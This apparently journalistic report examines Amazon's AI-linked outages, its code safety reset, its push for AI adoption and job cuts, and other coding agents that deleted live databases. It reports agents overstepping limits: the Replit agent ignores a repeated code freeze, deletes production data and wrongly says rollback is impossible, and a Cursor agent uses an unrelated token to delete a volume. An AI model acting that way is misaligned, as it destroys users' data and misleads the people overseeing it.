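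Assistants that answer questions about a company's systems usually search its internal documents first. A program finds pages that seem relevant and gives their text to a language model, which writes an answer. If a page describes how a system worked two years ago and nobody has marked it as out of date, the model may present the old instructions as current. An engineer who opened the page might notice its date or the name of a colleague who left long ago, but the assistant's answer may not include either.

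Amazon's word "inferred" suggests the tool did more than copy the page. It may have combined an old fact with a wrong guess about the present system. Without the question, the answer and the wiki page, there is no way to tell how much of the error came from the page and how much from the model.

On 2 March an engineer seems to have acted on advice based on an outdated document. An outdated document later misled the incident agent of Somarouthu's team at AWS too, but a person noticed the error.

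The March outage was quite different from the one in December. By the FT's account, Kiro ran the commands that deleted Cost Explorer's environment, so narrower permissions would have stopped it. In March, Q only had to produce text. Even if it had had no permission to change anything, the engineer could still have made the same change with her own permissions.

### 5 March: orders down 99%

The second outage began at about 2 pm New York time on Thursday 5 March. TTNews' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers* reports that product listings and checkout options produced error pages. Users also complained of fluctuating prices, app crashes and missing order histories, according to Rooprai. Reports on Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 pm, so the disruption lasted roughly six hours.

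Amazon publicly apologised that "some customers" might have had problems while shopping, but internal figures that Business Insider published showed that orders in its North American marketplaces fell by 99%. The company lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as it lost on 2 March.

Downdetector received 22,000 complaints, while Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Most people who can't check out don't report it to a third-party website, so the number of complaints shows when an outage started and eased but is a poor measure of how many customers were affected.

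The figure of 6.3 million lost orders may also considerably overstate the lost revenue. Amazon hasn't explained its method, but it presumably compared the orders it received with the number it would normally expect. Many shoppers probably came back that evening or the next day and bought the same things, so some of those orders were late rather than lost. The 99% fall is also more likely to describe the worst part of the outage than all six hours, since complaints eased gradually.

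Amazon's public and internal explanations of the cause agree reasonably well. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the problem was "related to a software code deployment", meaning the release of a change to the live site. According to the internal documents, someone had deployed the change without using Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving changes.

Neither explanation includes AI. An AI tool may have written part of the change without anyone mentioning it, but Amazon has denied that AI-written code was involved in any of the outages. Nobody has published evidence against that denial for the 5 March outage.

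The size of the failure suggests another problem besides the missing approval. If a bad change is released in stages, as Liguori described at AWS, it should break only a small share of orders before the system reverses it. Orders fell by 99% across a continent, so either the change reached nearly every machine at once or it affected something they all depended on. Amazon hasn't said which. Its retail teams may also have used a different process from the one Liguori described.

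Several accounts conflate the two outages. The headline of Fortune's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) blamed the website's crash on "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki, and the article began with the six-hour outage. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* similarly describes the blocked checkouts and then the bad advice as though one had led to the other. A reader of either could easily conclude that an AI tool caused Amazon to lose more than six million orders. If the documents and Amazon's post are both accurate, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the outage involving AI, just under 2% of the combined losses from the two days.

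Wharton also calls the wiki error a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model makes up. That may be wrong, because the tool may have accurately repeated an outdated page. In that case, a more capable model might have given the same answer, and Amazon would have needed to correct or remove the page, or have the assistant show engineers how old its sources were.

The FT reported four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week, but details of only two are public. Amazon referred to "a few" outages of varying length and impact and said they were separate and unrelated.

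### The meeting on 10 March

Amazon discussed the outages on Tuesday 10 March at a meeting called This Week in Stores Tech (TWiST). Senior vice president Dave Treadwell, who had co-signed the memo recommending Kiro four months earlier, led the meeting. He had written in an email to staff beforehand that the site's availability "has not been good recently", according to the FT.

The FT described a mandatory "deep dive" into the outages. Amazon replied that TWiST was a regular weekly meeting where retail technology teams review the store's performance. These descriptions can both be right, since a company can make attendance at its usual meeting mandatory for one week and spend most of it on recent problems. But Amazon's reply makes the meeting sound less urgent than Treadwell's notes do. According to CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, he wrote that the run of "Sev 1" incidents,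 Amazon's most serious category, needed immediate attention.

The dispute about AI comes mostly from a briefing note for this meeting. The FT reported that Amazon's staff had written of a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that single changes had broken a great deal, and had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. Tom's Hardware, also citing the FT, adds that the staff acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI were still incomplete.

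That statement is cautious, listing AI among other factors without assigning it a specific share of the blame. It covers how engineers used the tools and what checks Amazon had around them, as well as the quality of the tools' output.

Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The FT saw the note both with and without it, according to Roytburg. Fortune reported a week later that CNBC had also seen documents that originally included the reference, so the FT isn't the only source for it.

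The reason for the deletion is unknown. Amazon may have wanted to keep an embarrassing admission out of a document that many employees would read, particularly three weeks after the FT's article on Kiro. Or a colleague may have checked the draft against the individual incidents, found that AI was involved in only one, and removed the claim because it was too broad. In that case, narrowing the claim would have been more accurate than removing it, since Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved in one outage.

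Treadwell wrote in the note that the trend had begun in the third quarter of 2025, at least five months before the March outages. The note was therefore about a longer series of incidents, most of which nobody outside Amazon can identify. One of them could be the Q Developer incident, the second in the FT's February article. It would fit the description well if it happened in the retail business, but no source connects it to the note.

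### Amazon's reply to the Financial Times

Amazon published its rebuttal on 11 March. Quinn noted that it was the second post in three weeks with a title beginning "Correcting the Financial Times report", and said he couldn't remember AWS ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. Amazon mainly objected to the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages. It said that only one incident had involved AI tools, none had involved AI-written code, and AWS had not been affected.

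Much of this is compatible with the briefing note, which referred to AI-assisted changes, a much broader category than AI-written code. A change is AI-assisted if an AI tool wrote, advised on or carried out any part of it. The engineer who followed Q's advice made an AI-assisted change, even if she typed all of it herself. Amazon could therefore deny that AI had written any of the code without contradicting the note.

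Amazon's post also covered a shorter period than the note. The post was about outages "over the course of a week", whereas the note was about a trend since the previous summer. There could have been one incident involving AI in that week and several more in the months before. Amazon hasn't said how many of the earlier incidents involved AI tools, and that number would be far more informative than its count for one week.

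Accounts of the wiki incident still conflict. Amazon wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI", and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Business Insider's document listed Q as a primary contributor. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Amazon's own description of the incident supports the document. The engineer made a mistake because she followed bad advice from an AI tool. If the tool had given correct advice, or had indicated that it had no answer, she would probably have done something else.

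AI would still be part of the cause even if it only passed on misleading information from the old wiki page. Amazon could argue that the wiki was the real problem, since an engineer who read the page directly might have made the same mistake. That argument is stronger than the similar one about December. Amazon also had a good reason to stress the weak safeguards, which deserve attention whatever tool the engineer used. They explain why her mistake did so much damage, but not why she made it.

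Quinn was scathing about this part of the post. In his summary, the AI didn't write bad code but "just read stale docs" and gave an engineer bad advice, which broke production because there were too few safeguards. He thought this was a poor defence of the tool, and it is. But it is also a more open account than the one Amazon gave in February. Amazon described what the AI tool had done and where its error came from, and said it had updated its internal guidance. It has never explained Kiro's part in the December outage in as much detail.

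Amazon's post now says "an AI tool" inferred the advice, but Roytburg, writing the day after the post appeared, quoted it as saying "an agent", and Wharton's version has "an AI agent". Amazon may have edited the sentence after publishing it. The change would suit Amazon, because an agent sounds more independent than a tool. It could also be a correction, if the engineer had simply asked an assistant a question. The wording doesn't change what happened, since in every version a person acted on the advice.

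### What the Financial Times corrected

Amazon complained that other outlets kept repeating false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions", but didn't list those assertions. The title of Amazon's post, "Correcting the Financial Times report", adds to the confusion because it refers to Amazon's reply, not to a correction by the newspaper.

Other outlets' summaries suggest that the FT may have revised its story to make clear that the version of the note used at the meeting no longer mentioned AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article from the afternoon of 11 March, relayed the FT's account of the note and its reference to AI, but not the deletion of that reference. Roytburg's article, published the next day, included the deletion and attributed it to the FT. Such a revision would count as a correction if the FT's first article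 had implied that the meeting discussed the original note, but it could equally have been new reporting.

The correction may instead have concerned AI-written code, the involvement of AWS or the rules on approval, since Amazon disputed all three. The FT doesn't seem to have withdrawn its main finding. Fortune was still reporting on 18 March that the original documents had cited AI-assisted changes, and Amazon doesn't deny in its post that the note once contained those words.

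### The 90-day reset

Treadwell's documents also set out a 90-day "code safety reset", Business Insider reported, covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples of these systems. Treadwell described the rules as "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store.

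"Friction" here means extra steps that slow a change. Amazon had spent years removing such steps by automating its releases. During the reset, it put some back, but only for systems where a mistake would do serious damage.

The first rule required two people to review an engineer's work before she changed the code of a Tier-1 system. Liguori says changes at AWS need approval from one colleague, so the rule would add one reviewer if the retail teams had the same standard. A second reviewer may not catch much that the first one misses. On 2 March, reviewers who trusted the same outdated wiki page would probably have approved the change.

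Engineers also had to use Modeled Change Management, an internal tool for documenting a planned change and getting it approved. This rule addressed the outage of 5 March, when someone deployed a change to production without going through the formal process. If engineers could still bypass the tool during the reset, the rule depended on their remembering it and choosing to follow it. It would be much more reliable if the deployment software refused any change that lacked an approved record.

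A third requirement was that engineers use an automated system that applied the rules of Amazon's central reliability engineering team. NDTV says the system adhered strictly to those rules, but the coverage doesn't list them. Such rules often concern how a change is released, for example whether it goes to a small group of machines first and whether engineers can reverse it quickly. A check like that could have limited the damage on both days, even if nobody had spotted the mistake in advance.

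Directors and vice-presidents also had to audit changes, according to Business Insider. They are unlikely to find many faulty lines of code, but their audits are better suited to finding teams that skip the approval process and discouraging managers from allowing this. Skipped approval was at least part of the problem on 5 March.

The last part of the plan was meant to continue beyond the 90 days. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard always gives the same result for the same input, such as a program that rejects every change without two approvals. An agentic safeguard uses an AI agent to examine a change, perhaps by reading the code and predicting which other systems it could break.

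Each kind covers a weakness of the other. The fixed program applies its rule regardless of anyone's arguments, but it only catches problems that somebody anticipated. The agent might detect that a harmless-looking setting controls delivery estimates in every country, though it could miss it another day. It could also rely on the same outdated wiki as the engineer, unless Amazon kept its documents current.

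The reset still relied on AI. Treadwell included agents, which Amazon planned to use to check the work of engineers who were themselves using AI tools.

### The dispute over senior sign-off

Many headlines were about a different rule. According to the FT, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Fortune that those engineers didn't need such approval, and it wrote in its post that reports of "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" were false.

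Amazon could truthfully say that it had no new rule for users of AI, even though the reset required more approvals for many of them. The rules that Business Insider reported applied to changes in about 335 systems, whoever made them and whatever tools they used. An engineer who had never used an AI assistant would still have needed two reviewers for a change to the payment system, while a colleague using Q on a minor internal tool would have needed no more approval than before.

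The denial was still rather misleading. In its post, Amazon called reports of new approvals for engineers using AI tools false, but didn't mention the reset or that it was tightening approvals across its most important retail systems.

The FT's report of a rule on senior sign-off may also have been accurate when Treadwell wrote his email. According to Rogelberg's summary, Treadwell planned to use part of the meeting to introduce extra limits on AI, including this one. Amazon issued its denials around the time of the meeting or afterwards. The company may have dropped the idea, or made it part of the wider rule about two reviewers, after managers discussed it. The FT may also have mistaken a proposal for a decision.

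Canadian Occupational Safety, which received its own statement from Amazon, reported a slightly narrower denial. It paraphrased Amazon as saying it was inaccurate that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for "every" AI-assisted change, which would leave open the possibility that some changes required it. But "every" may be the outlet's own word, and Amazon's statement to Fortune seems to have had no such limit.

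It's hard to be sure without the final instructions that engineers received, but Amazon appears to have considered requiring senior approval for AI-assisted changes and decided against it, at least as a general rule. Wharton nevertheless treats the rule as one Amazon introduced, and recommends that other companies require senior review of AI-assisted changes to critical systems. That advice may be sensible, but Amazon's experience can't support it if Amazon never had the rule.

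### After the 90 days

If the reset began around the time of the meeting, it ended in early June 2026. Amazon doesn't appear to have published anything about how it ended, including whether the two-reviewer rule lapsed, whether the lasting safeguards were ready in time, or whether the 335 systems had fewer serious incidents during those three months than in the three before.

Even those figures would be hard to interpret. A week with four severe outages is unusual, so the following weeks would probably have been better even without new rules. Engineers may also have put off risky changes until the reset was over, which would make the 90 days look safer and the period afterward look worse. To judge the rules, Amazon would need to compare similar changes inside and outside the Tier-1 systems.

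Amazon's retail side published a memo to its engineers in October. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) explained why Amazon's senior engineers didn't define good practice with AI when they revised the description of a software engineer's job. The senior engineers expected any definition to look "antiquated by this time next year" and feared that an outdated one would hold teams back. They chose to judge engineers by results and urged anyone not yet using AI to start as soon as possible.

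In March, Treadwell acknowledged that best practices for generative AI were not fully established. Seven months later, Amazon's senior engineers still thought it was too early to write them into the job description. That is reasonable, because a job description has to suit thousands of people doing different work. It would be a much weaker excuse for leaving such practices out of the rules for changing a payment system, because Amazon could revise those rules every few months as the tools improved.

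## Did Amazon's push to use AI, or its job cuts, contribute?

Speaking to reporters, some Amazon employees blamed the failures at AWS and on the shopping site on pressure from managers to use AI for almost everything. Others blamed job cuts, which they said had left their teams with more incidents to handle. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has publicly linked either one to a particular outage.

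Most of the evidence about staffing and the pressure to use AI describes conditions that make outages more likely. It doesn't show that the December outage wouldn't have happened without them. To show that pressure caused the outage, for example, someone would need to know that the engineer used Kiro because a manager was tracking their usage.

### Targets and tracking

Employees told Rosner-Uddin in February 2026 that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. It isn't clear whether the target was in place by December, but the pressure to use AI began earlier. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, a summary of a New York Times article from May 2025, reports that engineers considered AI officially optional but necessary to meet their output goals.

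Amazon tracked AI use through an internal system called Clarity, which also recorded office attendance, according to The Information's *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*. Bansal's 2026 Guardian article, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, describes dashboards that show managers which tools their staff use and how often. Some managers aimed to have at least 80% of their team using AI every week. One engineer said the principal engineer she reported to checked the dashboard daily.

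An Amazon spokesperson told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools", and said that the company doesn't instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. But the Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* reported in February that the tracking did feed into personnel evaluations. An employee also told Bansal that the template for promotion documents now includes a question about how the candidate has used AI. Amazon's statement may still be accurate, because managers can consider AI use without being told to, but an engineer who wants a promotion is unlikely to see the tools as optional.

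General pressure for speed is more likely than the weekly target to have contributed to the December outage. A developer could meet the target by having an AI tool write one test, without letting an agent repair a live service. A software engineer on the retail side told Bansal that the biggest question managers ask about any task is whether AI could do it faster. An engineer who hears that every week may well turn to an agent when something breaks. She might also do so without any pressure, because agents are often quick at finding faults.

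The memo recommending Kiro, which Reuters reported a few weeks before the outage, made it more likely that the agent in use would be Kiro. The choice of agent probably mattered less than the decision to use one at all. Kiro ran largely on Anthropic's models, as does Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, so a rival tool with the same access could easily have produced the same plan.

### Employees' experience of Kiro

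Bansal interviewed more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, all anonymously. A New York developer, called Dina in the article, said her job was now mostly fixing what AI breaks. She said Kiro often hallucinated and wrote flawed code, which she had to correct or throw away. Amazon laid her off a few days after the interview. A supply chain engineer said AI tools had helped her only about one time in three, and that checking the results with colleagues often took longer than doing the work herself.

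404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* describes an internal Slack channel where other Amazon employees posted memes about the company's AI coding product and called its output "slop".

Amazon replied that the "vast majority" of its teams were getting a lot of value from the tools. It gave Bansal no figures to support this, but half a dozen anonymous interviews aren't enough to refute it, since people with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of the discontent was about Kiro in particular, not about being told to use AI. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, about 1,500 employees supported a call for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code, another coding agent.

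Bad code also doesn't necessarily cause an outage, since reviewers can catch it first. The retail engineer told Bansal about a colleague who said an AI agent had saved him a week of work on a feature. The engineer looked at the code review and found dozens of comments pointing out basic problems. That wasted a lot of time, but the reviewers caught the mistakes. In December, by contrast, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon also denies that AI-written code was involved in any of the March outages. If that's true, complaints about Kiro's code have little to do with those outages.

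The employees' accounts of training are more relevant. A user experience researcher told Bansal that most of Amazon's AI training videos were optional and that the sessions he attended focused on building things as quickly as possible. Trainers advised people to review each step before letting the AI start building, but in several sessions the instructor also said they could just ask the AI to check its own work.

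This is consistent with the March briefing note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which admitted that safeguards for generative AI were incomplete. That is the best evidence that the push to use AI made failures more likely, because Amazon's own staff wrote the note for their colleagues. If a company urges thousands of engineers to adopt a tool before working out how to use it safely, some will use it unsafely. But the note didn't specify which incidents it covered, and somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

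### How the policies changed during 2026

The outages didn't lead Amazon to abandon its adoption goals. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider obtained in April. The retail division wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February. This target is more demanding than the separate goal of having 80% of developers use AI each week. Amazon also expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during the year.

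The same division had begun the 90-day reset in March. The two policies can coexist if the extra output is in less critical software, or if the new safeguards can handle it. Still, the division was asking engineers to work more slowly on some systems and much faster on others, which might be hard for a team that works on both.

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, Amazon began ranking employees earlier in the year by their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. By May, some employees had responded by using an internal tool called MeshClaw to set agents to work on unnecessary tasks. Amazon had told employees that the statistics wouldn't count in performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were looking at the numbers anyway.

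Amazon restricted access to the team-wide figures and then closed KiroRank, an internal leaderboard. The official reason was that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging employees to use AI, according to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*. Amazon told 404 Media that a group of employees had created KiroRank and had never meant it to encourage usage for "usage's sake".

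Treadwell, the executive running the reset, told staff more bluntly, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* found the timing awkward because Amazon still had a target of more than 80%.

The leaderboard is good evidence that measuring AI use changed how engineers behaved, but it can't explain the December outage because Amazon only started ranking token use in 2026. Amazon also began deploying MeshClaw widely only in the weeks before the FT's May article, too late to have contributed to the March outages. No reported outage has involved MeshClaw, but it may still be a risk, because it can start code deployments and one employee told the FT that its default security setup "terrifies me".

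Amazon also relaxed its preference for Kiro in May. Until then, teams needed formal approval to use outside coding tools on production code. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon made it easier to use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while a spokesperson said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro.

In October, Terkowitz told Amazon's engineers that counting tokens, tool adoption or code changes was a "deeply flawed" way to measure their work. He also wrote that these figures correlated well with the results that mattered, and Amazon continued to use them. He said engineers who found that AI didn't help should explain why to their managers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as calling this "a finding, not a failing." Managers were to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users, asking whether the heaviest users produced more and why the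 lightest used AI so little.

That is a more sensible policy than a leaderboard. It would have helped the engineers who told Bansal that AI slowed them down, provided their managers really accepted such findings. Amazon didn't present the change as a response to the outages. Treadwell and Terkowitz both mentioned cost, and Terkowitz also worried about needlessly complex software.

### The job cuts and "Sev2" incidents

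Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, roughly 4% of its corporate staff, according to the German broadcaster DW. It cut another 16,000 in January 2026. Together, the two rounds came to nearly a tenth of the corporate workforce.

Accounts differ on how many engineers lost their jobs. Roytburg reported that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, while *A high blast radius*, a blog post by the software company Tessl, listed engineers among the groups heavily affected across both rounds. To judge whether the cuts contributed, we would need to know how many of the people laid off worked on Cost Explorer or the shopping site's checkout, and Amazon hasn't said.

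Amazon gave several reasons for the cuts. In its October announcement, it wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet, and that it planned to keep removing layers of management. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, later told investors that the cuts were about culture. A team that has lost half its engineers faces much the same risk of outages whatever the reason for the cuts.

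The main evidence about staffing comes from engineers who told the Financial Times that their business units faced more "Sev2s" every day as a result of the cuts. "Sev" is short for severity, and lower numbers are worse. Companies use these labels so that the engineer on call knows how quickly to respond. At the software company Atlassian, for example, a Sev 1 might be a service that is down for all customers, and a Sev 2 a service that is down for some. Both trigger an alert at any hour, while a Sev 3 is a minor inconvenience that can wait until the working day.

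Each company sets its own severity scale, according to documentation from Rootly, which sells incident-management software. The FT describes Amazon's Sev2s as incidents that need a rapid response to avoid a product outage. By that definition, engineers may fix a Sev2 before any customer notices, so more Sev2s don't necessarily mean more outages.

Amazon disputes that job cuts were responsible for an increase in recent outages. The engineers were talking about Sev2s rather than outages, so they and Amazon could both be right if the remaining staff dealt with the extra incidents before they caused outages. Amazon's denial, as the FT reported it, doesn't make clear whether outages had increased at all.

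The engineers could also be right about their workload even if the systems have not become less reliable. A team that takes over another's software after job cuts also takes over its alarms, so it gets more Sev2s a day even if the total across the company stays the same. That would still be worrying, because a tired engineer responsible for unfamiliar software is more likely to approve a command without reading it.

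She may also be more likely to give the whole problem to an agent. The Financial Times' *Multiple AWS developers say they are asked to take on new roles* describes developers using AI to take on extra work, including technical writing, as Amazon tried to run "leaner" operations. The two explanations therefore overlap, since teams with fewer staff have a reason to rely on AI, and Amazon has a reason to cut staff if it expects AI to do more of the work.

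The January job cuts came after the December outage, so they can't have contributed to it. The October cuts could have, although most of the affected employees had 90 days to look for another job inside Amazon, and many may still have been on the payroll in mid-December. Treadwell traced the run of incidents on the retail side to the third quarter of 2025, before either round of cuts, so these cuts didn't start it, though they may have made it worse. Amazon's earlier cuts, which eliminated more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, might have started it.

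Kiro's launch in July 2025 fits the start of the trend better, but the timing isn't strong evidence either. A company as large as Amazon changes many things in any quarter, and its engineers were using AI tools well before Kiro.

In January, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that announcing broad reductions every few months was "not our plan", according to DW. Smaller cuts followed, including an October 2026 round that fell mainly on the division that runs the shopping site, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Another round of fewer than 1,000 jobs came in December and affected Kindle, books and human resources, among others, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026).

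Amazon has also been recruiting, and Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* covers its plan to hire thousands of interns and junior employees. They may eventually become excellent engineers, but a new graduate can't replace someone who has maintained a billing system for ten years and knows its undocumented settings. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how well a team can handle an incident.

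### The figures Amazon hasn't published

Amazon could test both explanations with its own records, but it would need to measure incidents per change. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and one causes an incident. With AI tools, it releases 300 changes a month and three cause incidents. Customers then experience three times as many failures, even though each change is as safe as before.

Amazon told the FT that it wanted customers and employees to benefit from AI's efficiency gains, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI. Both statements could be true even if the push to use AI was causing more outages, because engineers could be making more changes with the same rate of mistakes. A rise in incidents might therefore only mean that the division was busier, not that anyone's work had got worse.

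According to Shopifreaks, Amazon already tracks weekly deployments per engineer in its retail teams. That gives it much of the data it needs to compare teams that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, and teams that lost many engineers with those that lost few. The comparison would be imperfect, because teams with newer, simpler systems may have adopted AI first, and managers may have cut the most jobs where they thought the systems needed the least attention. Amazon could partly correct for this by comparing each team with its own record before the change.

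Even a clear result wouldn't show why the engineers used Kiro in December. If heavy users of AI had twice as many incidents per change, pressure to use AI would be a more likely contributor to the outage, but the engineers might still have chosen Kiro freely. Only they can say why they used it, and they haven't spoken publicly.

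## Have other coding agents deleted live systems?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, at least three other coding agents deleted databases that live websites or apps depended on: Replit's agent, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, which did so twice. Most of the people affected have published far more about what happened than Amazon has about the December outage. Their accounts show how an agent can go from an ordinary task to a deletion, though they can't establish what Kiro did.

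### Alexey Grigorev's course site

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026, a week after the Financial Times published its article on Kiro, he was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to AWS. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he teaches Terraform, the infrastructure tool he was using that night.

Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it has built. Grigorev already used Terraform to run his course platform on AWS, and he decided to add the new site to the same setup. In his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he estimates the saving at perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he rejected the advice.

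Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the AWS account as empty and started building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but some duplicates already existed. He told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those, and meanwhile copied the state file from his old computer.

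Grigorev pointed Claude to the old file so that it could compare the two sets of resources. Claude instead replaced the current file with the old one, and he didn't notice. When Claude then had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one, it proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler". With the laptop's original state file, that command would have done roughly what he wanted. But the old file listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted its database, network, servers and load balancers. Fortune gave the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but the swapped file mattered at least as much.

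Grigorev saw the proposal and let it go ahead because removing Terraform's resources through Terraform seemed logical. The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't prompt him to confirm.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and its automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. He had the platform back about 24 hours after the deletion.

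"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had delegated commands that he should have checked, and had never fully tested his backups. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works.

### The Replit agent and Jason Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's instructions. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

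Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But this "code freeze" existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. Lemkin also hadn't realised that Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, so the agent could delete live data without mistaking one database for another.

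The reason for the deletion is less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A language model produces that kind of explanation from the text of the conversation, so it may sound convincing without being the real reason the model issued the command. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the app back. He recovered the data himself, though neither account gives the time it took. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

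Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days he announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would be a real freeze. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the accident but would have led him to challenge what the agent told him afterwards.

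### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single delete request, which took nine seconds.

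Railway confirmed most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab published the same command and agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's agreement on these facts is good evidence because Crane was publicly blaming the company at the time, and it had good reason to dispute any errors in his account.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. He wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's setup process had made the broadest one the easiest to create.

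Crane also thought the backups had been deleted with the volume, and he restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. It eventually recovered everything. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps off-site copies and that the deletion had only made the user's backups look unavailable.

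Railway's API didn't ask anyone to confirm the request. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, while users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which Tom's Hardware read as an admission of some responsibility.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked before running the command, or whether someone had turned those requests off. Amazon's account of Kiro omits the same details. Crane also cites a Cursor employee who, in December 2025, acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. So an agent's own safeguard can fail even when it is switched on.

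The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's, but it is probably about right, because such a guess fits both the task and the command. Crane blamed Cursor for relying on written rules that its agent could ignore, and thought Railway's failings were arguably worse.

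Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had used the same API call to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the one with the production data. The customer's forum post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), doesn't mention an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The incident supports Amazon's argument that a person can do the same damage by hand, and suggests that Railway already knew about the weakness.

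### A live database in the wrong setting

On 28 July 2026, Claude Code, running the newer model Claude Opus 5, wiped a personal website's database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The account comes from an anonymous developer on Reddit, so this incident is less well documented than the other three. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure.

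The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing that structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay every previous change in a scratch copy called a shadow database. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma wipes this copy at the start of every run without asking, since it should contain nothing of value. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address for it.

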